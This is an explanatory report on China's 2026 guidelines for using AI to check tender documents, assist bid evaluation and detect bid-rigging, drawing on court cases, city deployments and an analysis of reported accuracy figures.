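# China's 2026 guidelines on using AI against corruption in public bidding

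## How public tendering works in China and how it is rigged

On 10 February 2026, China's National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, and seven other agencies released guidelines on using AI throughout public tendering. Under the guidelines, AI tools are to check tender documents, help evaluate bids, monitor the evaluators and look for signs of bid-rigging. The tools are to be in use in some provinces and cities by the end of 2026 and more widely by the end of 2027.

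In tendering, a public body or state-owned company (the tenderer) invites companies (the bidders) to compete for a contract and chooses among them by rules it has published beforehand. Before China had open tendering, public bodies often went straight to the company they wanted, according to Wang Conghu, a procurement scholar at Renmin University, in Phoenix's *AI抓贪官，找陈年旧账里的破绽* (2026), an interview from November. On paper, open tendering ended that practice, but the contracts are still tempting. Wang reckons that one project can keep a construction firm in business for a year or more. In bid-rigging, bidders secretly arrange who will win, either among themselves or with someone on the tenderer's side.

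### Two laws

Public procurement in China falls under two laws. The Tendering and Bidding Law, in force since 2000, mostly covers construction. It requires tenders for large infrastructure and utility projects, projects that use state money, and projects funded by foreign loans or aid. The requirement extends to related design, supervision and major equipment. The threshold for construction is 4 million yuan. The NDRC coordinates policy, while other ministries supervise tenders in their own sectors.

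The finance ministry oversees the Government Procurement Law, which governs what public bodies buy out of their budgets, largely goods and services. A county would normally build a new road under the tendering law and buy office computers under the procurement law. Government procurement grew from about 101 billion yuan in 2002 to 3.3 trillion yuan, or 2.4% of GDP, in 2025 (Shen Cheng, *我国拟修改政府采购法*, Xinhua, 2026).

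Both laws are under revision. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, gave the two drafts a first reading in June 2026, and the public could comment until 25 July, according to *China's legislature takes up revisions of government procurement laws*. Wei Hongyi's *人大常委会丨我国拟修法完善招标投标领域监管措施防治腐败* (2026) reports that an NDRC official put preventing corruption first among the aims of the tendering draft. That draft also commits the state to promoting AI in tendering. The procurement draft has a chapter on digital transactions and would require complete documentation of each purchase, according to China Daily's *Draft law targets greater transparency in government procurement system* (2026). Neither draft appears by name on the agenda for the legislature's session of 2–6 November, which Xinhua published in *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026). Both are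 probably still waiting for a second reading, and the existing laws remain in force.

### One contract from plan to signature

Suppose a county wants to rebuild a road. It first needs project approval and either the money or a secured source for it. It must then publish a tender plan, a short notice of what it intends to build and what sort of company may apply. This requirement comes from the NDRC's *招标人主体责任履行指引* (2025), a guide to tenderers' responsibilities in force since 1 January 2026. The draft revision of the tendering law, *中华人民共和国招标投标法(修订草案)* (2026), would make it statutory. A tenderer without the staff to run a tender hires a tendering agent, a firm that drafts the documents and organises the proceedings.

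The tenderer or its agent next writes the tender document, which sets out the work, the conditions for taking part, the scoring rules and the main terms of the contract. By law, the document must not name a particular supplier or include anything that favours or shuts out a bidder. Companies must have at least 20 days from its release to submit bids. During that time the tenderer must keep secret which companies have collected the document, and how many, since a company that knows its rivals can approach them.

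Each bidder submits a bid with its price, technical plan and proof of qualifications. Bids for construction work also include the proposed project manager's record and a list of machinery. Bids stay sealed, or encrypted on an electronic platform, until the deadline, and the tenderer rejects late bids. If fewer than three companies bid, the tenderer has to run the tender again.

Staff unseal or decrypt every bid in public at the deadline. They read out or display the bidders' names and prices and file a record of the session.

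An evaluation committee then scores the bids. It must have an odd number of members, five or more, and at least two thirds of them must be technical or economic experts with eight years' experience in their field. For ordinary projects the tenderer can draw the experts at random from an official pool, and their names stay secret until the result is known. Some tenders go to the bidder with the lowest acceptable price. In others the committee weighs price against technical merit, which leaves far more room for judgement. The committee submits a written report recommending candidates.

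Tendering usually takes place at a trading centre, a local public institution that runs the platform and the rooms. Wang compares the centre to a stage because it invites the experts and keeps the documents but takes no part in the scoring.

The tenderer picks the winner from the recommended candidates. Before publishing their names, it must read the committee's report. Under the NDRC's guide, it should send the report back if, for example, some scores are oddly high or low. Losing bidders can object, and the tenderer must suspend the process until it has answered them. The tenderer and the winner sign a contract within 30 days of the award notice, on the terms of the tender and the winning bid. The winner may subcontract minor parts of the job but may not pass the whole job to someone else.

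Each step produces records, and the guide requires tenderers to keep all of them, from the first approval to the last contract change, for at least 15 years. Until recently, much of this material was on paper. On field visits, Wang saw trading centres that had set aside rooms for bid documents thicker than dictionaries, some of which had gathered dust in a basement for years.

### How people rig a tender

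The earliest opportunity to rig a tender comes before anyone has bid, through tailored conditions. These are requirements written to favour one company, such as a type of past project that only it has completed or a technical parameter that only its product meets. Wang compares this to a person who has already met someone and then lists requirements for a partner, down to height, weight, flat and car, so that anyone may apply but only that someone fits.

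The other methods are easiest to see in court files. The Supreme People's Procuratorate (2023), China's top prosecuting body, published five model cases of bid-rigging as guidance for prosecutors. It chose them for their lessons, so they are weak evidence of how common each method is, but they do include prices.

A cover bid is a bid made to lose, so that a rigged tender looks competitive. Between 2018 and 2020, a manager at a leading construction-supervision company in Nanjing wanted four contracts in Hefei that required rare qualifications. He arranged for two other qualified companies to submit cover bids. In all four tenders the number of bidders only just reached the legal minimum, and his company won contracts worth 36.74 million yuan. Staff at one of these companies took 80,000 yuan for their help. The other company, which already did business with the winner, charged only for preparing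 the documents.

Some people borrow companies' licences because they cannot lawfully bid themselves. In 2017 five individual builders in Qidong, Jiangsu, learned of a tender for nine stretches of rural road. Through four go-betweens they recruited 11 licensed companies, had two assistants write all the bids and set all the prices, and won two stretches worth 39 million yuan. The winning companies kept a management fee and let the builders do the work. The builders paid about 976,000 yuan to the companies that lost and 164,000 yuan to the go-betweens. These payments came to roughly 3% of the contracts' value and nearly a quarter of the 5 million yuan in profit that the builders expected.

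Employees of state-owned companies also rig tenders. In Linyi, Shandong, a state-owned telecoms company did not qualify for a public IT project, so its employees bid under the name of another state-owned firm and used four more companies as cover. They wanted to improve their own performance figures, and they won at 35 million yuan, far above what the project cost.

When bids are also scored on technical merit, controlling the prices may not be enough, so bid riggers target the evaluators. In Shaoxing, Zhejiang, a group of project managers bid through several companies at once in 2020, with prices staggered to score well. Brokers bought the evaluators' names, which a hacker had stolen from the province's expert database, and paid some of the evaluators for high technical marks. The group won ten large projects worth 8.1 billion yuan in ten months and paid the brokers about 1% of the contract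 value. Prosecutors noticed the leak because the list of evaluators had existed for only a day before the bids were opened.

Tendering agents, who know the terms of a tender before bidders do, can also leak them, and so can officials. In Jiangmen, Guangdong, the head of a criminal gang bribed government staff for early news of projects and their confidential reference prices, and threatened some who would not cooperate. A former vice-mayor protected the gang. It won eight projects worth over 70 million yuan between 2016 and 2019 and paid its cover bidders 3,000 to 5,000 yuan each.

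Wang says bribes to officials have become harder to detect. The company may pay three or five years after winning the contract, or the official's relatives may hold a share in the business. The interview's editors add the case of Wu Yunyuan, chairman of a city investment company in Liuzhou, who left his money with the businessmen he had favoured and planned to collect it after he retired. He was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

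### The penalties

Bid-rigging alone carries a maximum of three years in prison, so longer sentences require other crimes too. The Shaoxing defendants received up to eight years and three months for bid-rigging, bribery and trading in personal data, and the Jiangmen leader's 25 years were mainly for running a criminal organisation. Prosecutors are often lenient in less serious cases. In Qidong they charged six people, who received between two months' detention and eight months in prison, but did not charge 24 others or any of the 11 companies. In the Linyi and Hefei cases, the companies reformed their internal controls and prosecutors then charged nobody.

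The tendering law adds administrative penalties. A rigged award is void. The company is fined 0.5% to 1% of the contract's value, loses its illegal gains and, in serious cases, is barred from compulsory tenders for one to two years. The draft revision would raise the fine to between 2% and 10% and extend the maximum ban to three years. Wu Wei reported in *招标投标法修订草案初审，串通投标等违法行为罚款拟提高* (2026) that it would also bar responsible staff at tendering agents from the trade, for life in the worst cases. The current low rates have affected criminal fines too. Prosecutors in Shaoxing referred to them when recommending fines for bid-rigging, and the court imposed about 17 million yuan, roughly 0.2% of the value of the contracts won. It also confiscated 25 million yuan in illicit proceeds.

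### A road in Nan County

The arithmetic is clearest in a smaller case, a road contract that Nan County in Hunan put out to tender in late 2021. The journalist Liu Baoqi reconstructed the case in *一场精心编排的招投标围猎游戏* (2026), a report for China National Radio's website that uses pseudonyms for the people involved. The contract had a price ceiling of about 22 million yuan. Bids first had to pass a review of their commercial and technical documents, and the best price among those that passed won.

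Zhang Chao ran the business department of a construction company in Yiyang, the city the county belongs to, and had spent 18 years in tendering. Guo Qing, who handled the project at the tendering agent, knew him well and brought the unpublished draft of the tender document to Zhang's office for comment. Guo's reason was partly innocent, since the draft contained errors and Zhang was an expert, but he also admitted that the revised scoring rules favoured Zhang's company. Zhang compared this to a teacher giving a pupil the answers before the exam.

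After the notice was published, Zhang promised 20,000 yuan to each of the seven companies in the province that he regarded as serious rivals if they would bid without trying to win. Then more than 40 companies came to a preparatory meeting, which worried him. Twelve eventually bid: his own, the seven, and four from other provinces that he did not know.

For those four, Zhang turned to an old schoolmate, Liu Lu, a well-connected go-between. Zhang told him that a company could stay in if its price was no more than 13% below the ceiling, and otherwise had to drop out. (A price 13% below exactly 22 million yuan is 19.14 million, slightly less than the winning price, so the true ceiling was perhaps a little higher or the discount applied to some other base.) Liu Lu reached three of the companies but not the fourth, which was from Sichuan. He told Zhang he had reached all four and charged 30,000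 yuan for them. He passed on 16,000 of this for two of the companies and 8,000 for the third.

Zhang's company won at about 19.42 million yuan. Its bill looked like this:

| Paid to | Amount (yuan) |
|---|---|
| Seven companies from Hunan, 20,000 each | 140,000 |
| Liu Lu, for the companies from other provinces | 30,000 |
| Total | 170,000 |

That is just under 0.9% of the contract. If honest competition had forced Zhang to cut his price by one percentage point, his company would have received 194,000 yuan less, which is more than he spent buying off ten of his eleven rivals. Nobody knows how far the price would have fallen, so the county's loss is unknown.

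The fines do little to change this. At current rates, a company in this position faces a fine of 97,000 to 194,000 yuan. Even the highest fine and the bribes together come to less than 2% of the contract. The draft revision would raise the range to between 388,000 and 1.94 million yuan. At present the main deterrents are prison, exclusion from future tenders and loss of the profit, all of which depend on the offence being detected.

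### Professional rings

Two of the companies that lost in Nan County bid on the orders of a man whom the report calls Liu Weipeng. In 2020, he and three partners, all experienced in tendering, each put in 20,000 yuan to start a business selling cover bids. They controlled the bidding rights of eight licensed companies, mostly from other provinces, and employed clerks who each handled one or two of the companies. According to a second report by Liu Baoqi, *串通投标事件频发背后* (2026), Liu Weipeng charged 5,000 to 10,000 yuan for a contract in the millions and 15,000 to 20,000 for one in the tens of millions. He blamed the trade partly on the three-bidder rule, since a tenderer who attracts too few companies must start again.

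Police put the value of the tenders involved at 3 billion yuan, and in May 2025 a court sent Liu Weipeng and others to prison. Liu Weipeng said that the ring never won contracts itself and made its money from fees, but according to the second report, it also resold contracts it had won.

A police officer who led a similar investigation in another city in central China, identified by the pseudonym Duan Chengwei, says the type of offender has changed. Companies used to band together for one tender and then do the work. The newer groups rig tenders as their main business, year after year and across regions. They cultivate agents, project owners and evaluators, and once they win a contract they sell it on instead of doing the work themselves. They also remove technical traces that would link their bids and disguise payments as ordinary business expenses.

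Bid riggers prefer to target publicly funded schools, hospitals, rural roads and bridges. Cao Jijun, who heads the economic crime unit in Shucheng County, Anhui, says this is because the state pays reliably, the work is simple and many companies qualify for it. A single tender can draw a hundred bidders, so a few hired ones hardly stand out.

Duan estimates that fees and resale take 30% to 50% of a project's construction money, and says this leads to shoddy building. He offers no supporting figures, and the prosecutors' cases do not support his claim as a general rule. The roads in Qidong passed inspection and satisfied the villagers, and two of the rigged contracts in Hefei were part of projects that won awards for quality or site safety. His estimate may hold where a contract is resold several times.

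These groups are hard to catch because so little of their paperwork is false. The companies exist, hold valid licences and submit complete bids on time, and every legal step takes place in the proper order. Their prices are intended to deceive, but Cao says that the documents alone do not reveal this intention. Zhang Liang, an investigator on the Nan County case, adds that such schemes often surface years later, with the evidence spread over several provinces.

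Liu Weipeng's ring came to light in April 2023, when police in Nan County were going through old leads and found that five apparently unrelated construction companies had given the same contact person in tenders across Hunan. No single bid would have revealed this link. The contact was 19, had left school after junior secondary, and had handled over 110 bids in little more than a year.

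## What the February 2026 guidelines say

The guidelines' full title is *Implementation Opinions on Accelerating the Promotion and Application of AI in Tendering and Bidding*. The NDRC issued them with six ministries (industry and information technology, housing and urban-rural development, transport, water resources, agriculture and rural affairs, and commerce) and the State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees the largest state-owned companies. Han Kun Law Offices' *新法规目录* (2026), a monthly list of new rules, dates the document to 6 February, four days before its release.

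The same eight bodies issued the NDRC's guide to tenderers' responsibilities in October 2025. The finance ministry, which runs government procurement, is not among them, so the guidelines mainly cover projects like the county's road, not purchases like its office computers. The police and the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI), the Communist Party's anti-corruption body, are not among the eight either.

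The guidelines are "implementation opinions", which are policy instructions from ministries to the departments below them. They rank beneath laws, State Council regulations and ministerial rules. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, a document of this rank cannot create penalties, so nobody can fine a bidder for breaching the guidelines. A provincial department that ignores them may have to answer to its superiors. The guidelines do not change the evaluation committee's legal role, so the AI tools can only advise.

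### The 20 scenarios

The guidelines list 20 tasks, called scenarios, for which tenderers, trading centres and supervisors are to use AI. Three cover preparing the tender, two bidding, three opening and evaluation, three the award, four managing the trading centre's site, and five supervision.

Three of the 20 uses have the earliest deadline. They are checking tender documents, assisting evaluation and identifying collusion. Each is aimed at a method of rigging found in the court files. The first targets conditions tailored to a particular bidder, the second targets bribed evaluators, and the third targets cover bids, which can be detected by comparing the bids with one another.

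The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* adds that the tools should supervise evaluation committees' decisions, use "human-like" reasoning to generate recommendations, and "dig for clues to suspected bid-rigging". Other uses are more routine. The trading centre in Shijiazhuang, the capital of Hebei province, has a chatbot that answers evaluators' questions about the rules. It also plans tools to help tenderers draft documents and to run opening sessions, according to Xie Chuchu's *AI+“双盲”，企业点赞“很阳光”* (2026).

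The table sorts these uses by purpose. The first three rows are the guidelines' priorities for 2026.

| Use of AI | Stage | Bearing on corruption | Bearing on efficiency or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking tender documents | Tendering | Finds tailored conditions | Shortens the review |
| Assisting evaluation | Evaluation | Leaves evaluators less room for favouritism | Saves hours of reading |
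| Identifying collusion | Supervision | Finds links between supposedly independent bids | Saves supervisors manual comparison |
| Supervising evaluators | Evaluation | Draws attention to unusual decisions | Slight |
| Drafting tender documents | Tendering | Reduces manual intervention | Finds a suitable template |
| Running the opening session | Opening | Can pick up irregularities | Schedules and guides the session |
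| Answering evaluators' questions | Evaluation | Slight | Looks up laws and policies |

Most of these uses both save time and limit corruption. A program that reads qualification certificates spares an evaluator the work and also removes a chance to overlook a friend's missing certificate. How much of the benefit comes from reducing corruption depends on how much discretion the evaluator had. Evaluators have far more room for favouritism when judging the quality of a construction plan than when checking whether a business licence is valid.

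### The two deadlines

*Eight Departments*, a news item from the outlet GMT8 Press, gives the targets in English. By the end of 2026, the three priority scenarios are to reach "full coverage in some provinces and cities". The target for 2027 is that "more key scenarios will be promoted nationwide" and that officials will have gathered experience in training models, applying them and building institutions around them. The item translates the first priority as checking "bid" documents, but the Chinese term, given in Ji Wenlei's *AI评标，如何守住裁量边界* (2026), refers to tender documents.

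The first target requires full coverage in selected provinces and cities, which ought to mean that every tender there goes through the tools. It does not specify which places or how many, so a handful of advanced cities could meet it. The second target covers the whole country but only requires "promotion", which a ministry could claim after a round of pilots. The press sometimes made the first deadline sound broader than it is. *China Vows to Use AI in Public Bidding to Boost Fairness* (Zhu, 2026) opens by reporting that China has required wide use of AI in tendering by the end of the year, then explains that this applies to selected provinces and cities.

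### Data, models and safeguards

According to Werner (2026), in *China Issues New Guidelines to Accelerate AI Adoption in Bidding and Tendering*, the guidelines require AI output to remain advisory. They call for shared data, model updates, algorithm registration and audits, and they address bias and unreliable output. They also provide for a link to disciplinary oversight, the Party's system for investigating its own officials.

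Shared data matters because a ring can spread its bids over many counties, as Liu Weipeng's did. Eight departments issued further rules in July 2026 that should make links between such bids easier to find. Wei Yukun's *事关招标投标领域信用管理 多部门作出部署* (2026) reports that the rules cover credit records for tenderers, bidders, agents and evaluators. The NDRC is to write a national data standard and connect the credit platforms with the trading platforms and the supervisors' systems. Tenderers may not hire an agent whose record shows any of seven kinds of serious misconduct, including bid-rigging, leaking confidential information and bribing evaluators.

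Hefei's trading centre in Anhui built a specialised model with the AI company iFLYTEK in 2024. According to Xinhua's *Across China* (2026), they trained it on 290 legal documents and 82.9 terabytes of data that included past tenders and bids. The state-owned Guangzhou Trading Group assembled more than 263 million records on project approvals, transactions and supervision before building its own specialised platform, as Chen Zeyun reports in *广州招投标系统有了“智慧大脑”* (2026).

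Zhejiang's water department took a cheaper approach, adding rules for judging water projects to Qwen, Alibaba's general-purpose model. According to Ji, more than 30 engineers spent about half a year preparing nearly 200,000 pieces of training text and over 2,000 evaluation rules, covering 15 types of structure such as dams, sea walls and tunnels. They marked where each point should appear in a bid and what counted as a good answer.

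Either approach can introduce bias. A model that learns from past tenders also learns from the rigged ones, since nobody knows which those are. One that learns from experts may pick up their preferences. In Zhejiang, two engineers labelled each item separately, and a third stepped in when they disagreed. Each engineer saw only a random selection of the scoring points, which also meant that no single engineer could sell a bidder the complete marking scheme.

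Large language models are known to produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones. An AI tool that checks tenders might cite a nonexistent rule or miss a certificate on page 800 of a bid. In Shijiazhuang, evaluators can click on any of the tool's findings to open the relevant page of the bid, and can then overrule the finding. The system logs each step. Evaluators who check the findings can easily correct errors, but a tired evaluator may accept the whole list without checking.

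The guidelines may extend algorithm registration to new systems, or they may only repeat a duty that some developers already have. China requires providers of some recommendation algorithms and public generative AI services to file details with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Those rules are aimed at services that could sway public opinion, and a checking tool used only by trading-centre staff does not obviously fall under them.

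The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025), issued jointly with the NDRC in October, cover the use of large models across government. Like the tendering guidelines, they are organised around scenarios. In one, a system answers the public's questions by retrieving material from official knowledge bases and drafting "reference replies" (in the English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). AI output in tendering similarly serves as a reference for the people who decide.

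The risks differ, however, because a company wrongly linked to a bid-rigging ring could lose a contract or face an investigation, whereas a citizen who gets a wrong answer about a permit can ask again. Bidders also have a strong financial incentive to learn how the model works. The October document neither tells governments how to choose a model nor recommends a supplier, so their systems can differ as much as those of Hefei and Zhejiang's water department.

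### Where the policy came from

The idea of using AI in tendering is older than the guidelines. In 2024 the General Office of the State Council, China's cabinet, published a document on reforming the tendering market. One clause called for merging tendering with big data, cloud computing, AI and blockchain. The October 2025 guide to tenderers' responsibilities also cites this document as its basis.

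Nanjing's plan for implementing the document divided the tasks among municipal departments and aimed to get the city's own successful practices written into the revised national laws. In 2025 Beijing's municipal economic information centre cited the document's AI clause when it invited developers to propose a large model for construction tenders. The centre offered them tendering rules, technical standards, related data and technical support, but left the choice of tasks fairly open.

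Hunan went further and built the administrative groundwork for AI into a provincial platform called "machine-managed tendering". The Hunan Development and Reform Commission and the provincial trading centre (2025) published a trial manual for tenderers and their agents in January 2025. Users first register and obtain a digital certificate for electronic signatures. They then enter the tender plan, register the project, divide it into lots and file the contract with the tendering agent before issuing the tender.

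A platform like this can show who filed each document and in what order. It would have been less useful in the case of the road in Nan County, also in Hunan, because it would not have recorded the conversation in Zhang Chao's office. The revised scoring rules would still have reached the platform, but software could at most have flagged the rules themselves.

A second source was the national AI strategy, "AI Plus", which the State Council (2025) released in August 2025 to spread AI through the economy and government. Governance is one of its six priority areas, and the Chinese text calls for AI to play a markedly larger part in it by 2027. The policy also aims for adoption of the latest smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The tendering guidelines' second deadline is also in 2027, and the guidelines give the ministries a concrete project to report under the strategy.

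The third came from the anti-corruption campaign. NDTV's *China Enlists AI To Sniff Out Corruption In Public Bidding* links the guidelines to President Xi Jinping's call, at a CCDI meeting in January 2025, to enrich the country's anti-graft toolbox. This explanation is incomplete, because the State Council document came out the year before Xi's speech. Hunan's manual dates from the same month as the speech, so its system must have been in development earlier. The speech more likely added urgency to a policy already under way.

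In January 2026 the CCDI published a set of corruption cases that investigators had pursued with AI, big data, blockchain and other technology, Phoenix reports. One case began with the scores of 26 bidders for a lighting project in Jiangshan, Zhejiang. Another, outside tendering, involved a former senior securities regulator accused of taking 2,000 units of the cryptocurrency ether.

### Is it an anti-corruption measure?

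Several English-language news outlets presented the guidelines as an anti-corruption measure. The Standard noted that they came out as the purge intensified. Zhu called them the latest step in the fight against corruption, but also said they were aimed at fairness and efficiency.

According to *Eight Departments*, the guidelines aim to improve services as well as supervision, support the "fair and efficient allocation of public resources" and bring order to the tendering market. Only five of the 20 scenarios concern supervision. The guidelines were issued by economic and sectoral ministries, whose interests include faster tenders and wider use of Chinese AI. Investors read the document in that light, and Stock News' *GLMS Securities* reported a broker's view that companies already selling AI for procurement stood to benefit.

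Still, the press was right to put fighting corruption first. All three tasks with a 2026 deadline directly concern bid rigging, and the link to disciplinary oversight would make little sense in a document that was only about efficiency. Promoting fair competition also overlaps heavily with fighting corruption. A tailored bidding condition shuts out honest companies whether the official who wrote it took a bribe, wanted to protect a local firm or copied it from an old document. A checking tool can flag the condition in each case, but it cannot determine which of these reasons was behind it.

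### Progress towards the first deadline

With less than a month to go, the published accounts come from individual cities, sectors and companies, and mostly rely on figures from the bodies that run the systems. They show that work is widespread but at very different stages of completion.

| Place or body | Checking tender documents | Assisting evaluation | Identifying collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
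| Hefei | About 36,000 documents from the start of 2025 to June 2026 | In use, including for a purchase of lifts | In use |
| Guangzhou | 4,100 projects by June 2026 | Some construction contracts | Over 138,000 projects across Guangdong analysed by June 2026 |
| Shijiazhuang | In use | Available since 15 May 2026 | No use reported |
| Zhejiang water projects | No use reported | Across the province since September 2026 | No use reported |
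| Inner Mongolia Power Group | No use reported | In use by August 2026 | Alerts built into the evaluation tool |

Guangzhou's progress is the easiest to compare with the list of scenarios. According to Chen, its trading group had eight scenarios running by mid-June and planned to have 14 AI applications by the end of the year. If each application corresponds to one scenario, six scenarios would still not be in use at the end of 2026, which the guidelines allow. The three priorities matter more for meeting the deadline, and by June Guangzhou had tools for all of them. However, it was using the evaluation tool for only some construction contracts, so coverage was not yet complete.

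Zhejiang has the nearest thing to a provincial implementing plan. Its water department, working with the provincial data bureau and a local laboratory, first tried its evaluation system in April on projects in places such as Chun'an and Yuhang. It extended the system to the whole province in September and plans to cover all water projects by the end of 2026. Ji quotes an engineer who said they started with water because hardly any two projects are alike, so a system that can handle them should be easier to adapt elsewhere. The department also had structured records of companies' past work, staff and credit that the system could check bids against. The plan would fulfil one of the three priorities, but only for water projects.

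In Inner Mongolia, the regional trading centre issued guidance on using AI to standardise evaluation, and the state-owned power company then installed its own tool in August, six months after the national guidelines. Yang Wei's *内蒙古首家区属国企实现AI智能辅助评标* (2026) reports that it was the first company owned by the regional government to do so. Shijiazhuang's evaluation tool went live in May, and the city first used it in an anonymised evaluation on 3 July, for a power-supply contract with 29 bidders.

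The central government is turning parts of the policy into more detailed rules. In July the NDRC and other departments issued measures on how trading centres manage tenders on site, including requirements for the centres' use of AI. TMTPost's *中国进一步规范公共资源交易中心招标投标现场管理* (2026) reports that the measures bar the centres from carrying out inspections, imposing penalties or taking over the tenderer's responsibilities. If a centre's software raises an alert, the centre therefore has to leave any penalty to the supervising department. These measures and the credit rules take effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the first deadline.

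## Checking tender documents for conditions written to favour one bidder

Tailored conditions are in the tender documents before any company bids, so a supervisor can in principle remove them before they do harm. For this reason, Guangzhou's trading group checks each document before the tender notice goes online, and Shijiazhuang's platform checks each one when the tenderer uploads it.

Hunan intervenes even earlier. In the interview with Phoenix, Wang explains that a tenderer planning a road enters its length and scale, and the province's system works out which qualifications and past contracts the standards require. The tenderer writes less of the document, so it has less opportunity to tailor the conditions to one bidder.

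### From clause to alert

Suppose the tender document for the county's road requires every bidder to have completed a road contract in the same city within the past three years. *公平竞争审查智能监测系统*, a purchasing specification on Henan province's government procurement website, describes in detail software that could handle such a clause. The specification sets out what a buyer wants, which may differ from what a supplier delivers, and the software is meant for local policy documents. But the task is much the same, and Beijing's call to developers mentions the same main components for tendering: a large language model, a retrieval system and a specialist knowledge base.

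The software first splits the document into clauses. A filter then searches them for suspicious words and patterns, such as "designated", "exclusive" or "local". It would flag the demand for contracts in the same city. Smaller language models trained to classify text then identify the type of violation and the companies or regions that the clause favours or excludes. This step should distinguish a demand for local experience from a harmless instruction to obey local noise limits.

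The system then searches for regulations and past violations relevant to the clause. It stores these texts as vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It retrieves the passages closest in meaning to the clause and gives both to a large language model. The model has to judge whether the clause appears to break a rule, name the rule and explain why. An expert reads the result and makes the decision.

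Henan's design saves computing power because only clauses flagged by the filter or the smaller models reach the large one. But a condition tailored to one bidder may never reach the large model if it is written in neutral technical language.

### What the citation prevents

A language model is less likely to cite a nonexistent rule when it is given the text of the regulation, and the software can reject any citation missing from its database. A reviewer can also compare the clause directly with the rule. Xinhua reports that Hefei's model limits invented answers by tying its output to specific regulations.

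The system may cite a real rule that is wrong for the tender. It might retrieve a provision from government procurement law for a construction tender, use an outdated version, or find a general ban without its exceptions. Splitting the document can also separate a condition from a sentence 40 pages later that softens it. Tender documents are also long enough that a model may look in the wrong place or fail to recognise a point that is there, as an expert on Zhejiang's water project told Ji general-purpose models sometimes do when reading bids.

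Citations mainly help reviewers catch false alarms. When the model wrongly passes a clause, it produces no citation for the reviewer to check.

### When a demand for experience is lawful

The requirement that bidders have had contracts in the same city is suspect because it has little to do with their ability to build the road. It would let a local company that had built one bad road bid, but not a company from the next city that had built ten good ones. It also makes collusion easier by keeping out companies from elsewhere, which were the ones Zhang Chao had trouble reaching in Nan County.

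*招标投标领域公平竞争审查规则* (2024), the fair competition review rules for tendering, contains the most specific rules on tender conditions written to favour one bidder. The NDRC and seven other departments issued the rules, which took effect on 1 May 2024. In an interview about them, the NDRC linked them to the Party's policy of breaking down local protectionism. Governments may not adopt policies that require bidders to have local contracts or awards, open a local branch, or pay taxes and social insurance locally. Governments' model tender documents may not award different scores according to where a bidder gained its experience, who owns it or how much registered capital it has.

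These rules apply to public bodies that make policy, which must review their tender documents by the same standards when they invite bids. The rules would therefore cover a county transport bureau. A state-owned company building the same road makes no policy, so the checker should instead cite the tendering law's implementing regulations. For compulsory tenders, those regulations forbid requiring the winner to have had contracts in a particular region, or giving bidders extra points for them. The clause is unlawful either way, but citing the wrong rule would give the tenderer an excuse to dismiss the alert.

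The tenderer could lawfully ask for one completed road of similar class and length anywhere in China. If it is worried about soft ground, it can ask for experience of building on soft ground. The scale also has to be reasonable. Requiring a previous 50-kilometre contract for a 10-kilometre road would exclude capable companies, even though the clause mentions no place. To detect this, the software has to compare the clause with the project description elsewhere in the document.

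The rules also bar governments from setting bidders' qualifications or technical conditions on the tenderer's behalf, which limits how far automation can go. A system like Hunan's can presumably suggest requirements based on existing standards, but one that blocked any others might infringe the tenderer's right to write its own document.

Sometimes the favouritism begins in a local policy that tenderers then copy. The State Council's *公平竞争审查条例* (2024), the general regulations on fair competition review, prohibit policies that restrict purchases to particular suppliers. A tool that checks policy documents, such as the one Henan wanted, could catch such restrictions before they reached many tenders.

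### Hefei's model

Hefei's trading centre and iFLYTEK used 82.9 terabytes of data for their model, but that figure is hard to interpret because scanned certificates and drawings take up far more space than text. Chen Daxing of the trading centre described the training to Xinhua. The model first learned from tens of thousands of documents. The developers then fine-tuned it on thousands of projects, adjusting it with examples of the work it was to do, before testing it on hundreds of cases and running live trials.

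In one tender for repairs to an outer wall, the model flagged a qualification requirement that broke the rules, correctly giving the reason that ordinary construction projects generally may not impose such restrictions. A word search might have found the requirement, but the model also had to classify wall repair as ordinary construction work. Since the ban is only general, a person still has to check whether the building is a special case.

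From the start of 2025 to June 2026, the system checked about 36,000 tender documents and flagged 3,264 questionable clauses, or roughly one for every 11 documents. Some documents probably had several, so at least 91% had none flagged. That could be because most tenderers follow standard texts and the law, or because the model missed clauses. The number of flagged clauses is not enough to determine which explanation is right, or how many of those clauses tenderers later changed.

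Experts later reviewed 657 projects that the model had monitored and unanimously accepted its results in 91.17% of them, or 599 projects. In the other 58, at least one expert presumably disagreed. The model also compares bids for signs of collusion and helps to evaluate them, and Xinhua does not separate these tasks from the checking of tender documents. The figure is encouraging about the findings that experts saw, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model missed, unless the experts also read the documents in full.

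### What "95% accurate" could mean

Guangzhou's checker tests each document against 137 compliance points and another 22 that trigger reminders. Xu Xubo, who leads the trading group's digital development team, told Chen that the checker finds unlawful, biased or exclusionary clauses and writes a report in three to five minutes. By June 2026 it had checked 4,100 projects, with a stated accuracy of 95%.

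Chen also says that the work used to take several hours and that efficiency has risen by more than 60%. Cutting several hours to five minutes would save well over 90% of the time, so the 60% figure may include the time people spend reading the report and checking its findings. If so, it is the more useful figure.

The 95% comes without a definition. It could mean any of the following:

| What the 95% might measure | What it would imply | Would missed clauses count? |
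|---|---|---|
| Alerts that were correct | 5 false alarms in every 100 alerts | No |
| Individual checks with the right result | About 7 errors per document, over 137 checks | Yes |
| Documents judged correctly as a whole | About 205 errors in 4,100 documents | Yes |
| Unlawful clauses that the tool found | 1 unlawful clause in 20 missed | Yes |

Only the last would directly measure how well the tool catches tailored conditions. The second and third count missed clauses, but a large number of easy passes can obscure them. Suppose one document in 11 contains an unlawful clause, a rate taken from Hefei's alerts only for illustration. A program that approved every document without reading it would judge 91% of documents correctly while missing every unlawful clause.

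Shijiazhuang's checker applies 53 rules in four groups, which cover exclusion of bidders, reasonableness, legal compliance and basic requirements. Xie gives its precision as over 95%, again without a definition. In machine learning, "precision" normally means the share of alerts that are correct, but a newspaper may use the word more loosely.

A trading centre could count missed clauses by having experts read in full a random sample of the documents its tool had passed, without seeing the tool's results. It could also run the tool on test documents after inserting clauses that regulators had already ruled unlawful. Neither Chen nor Xie reports such a test, so the published figures do not show what share of tailored conditions either city catches.

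### A specification that fits one company

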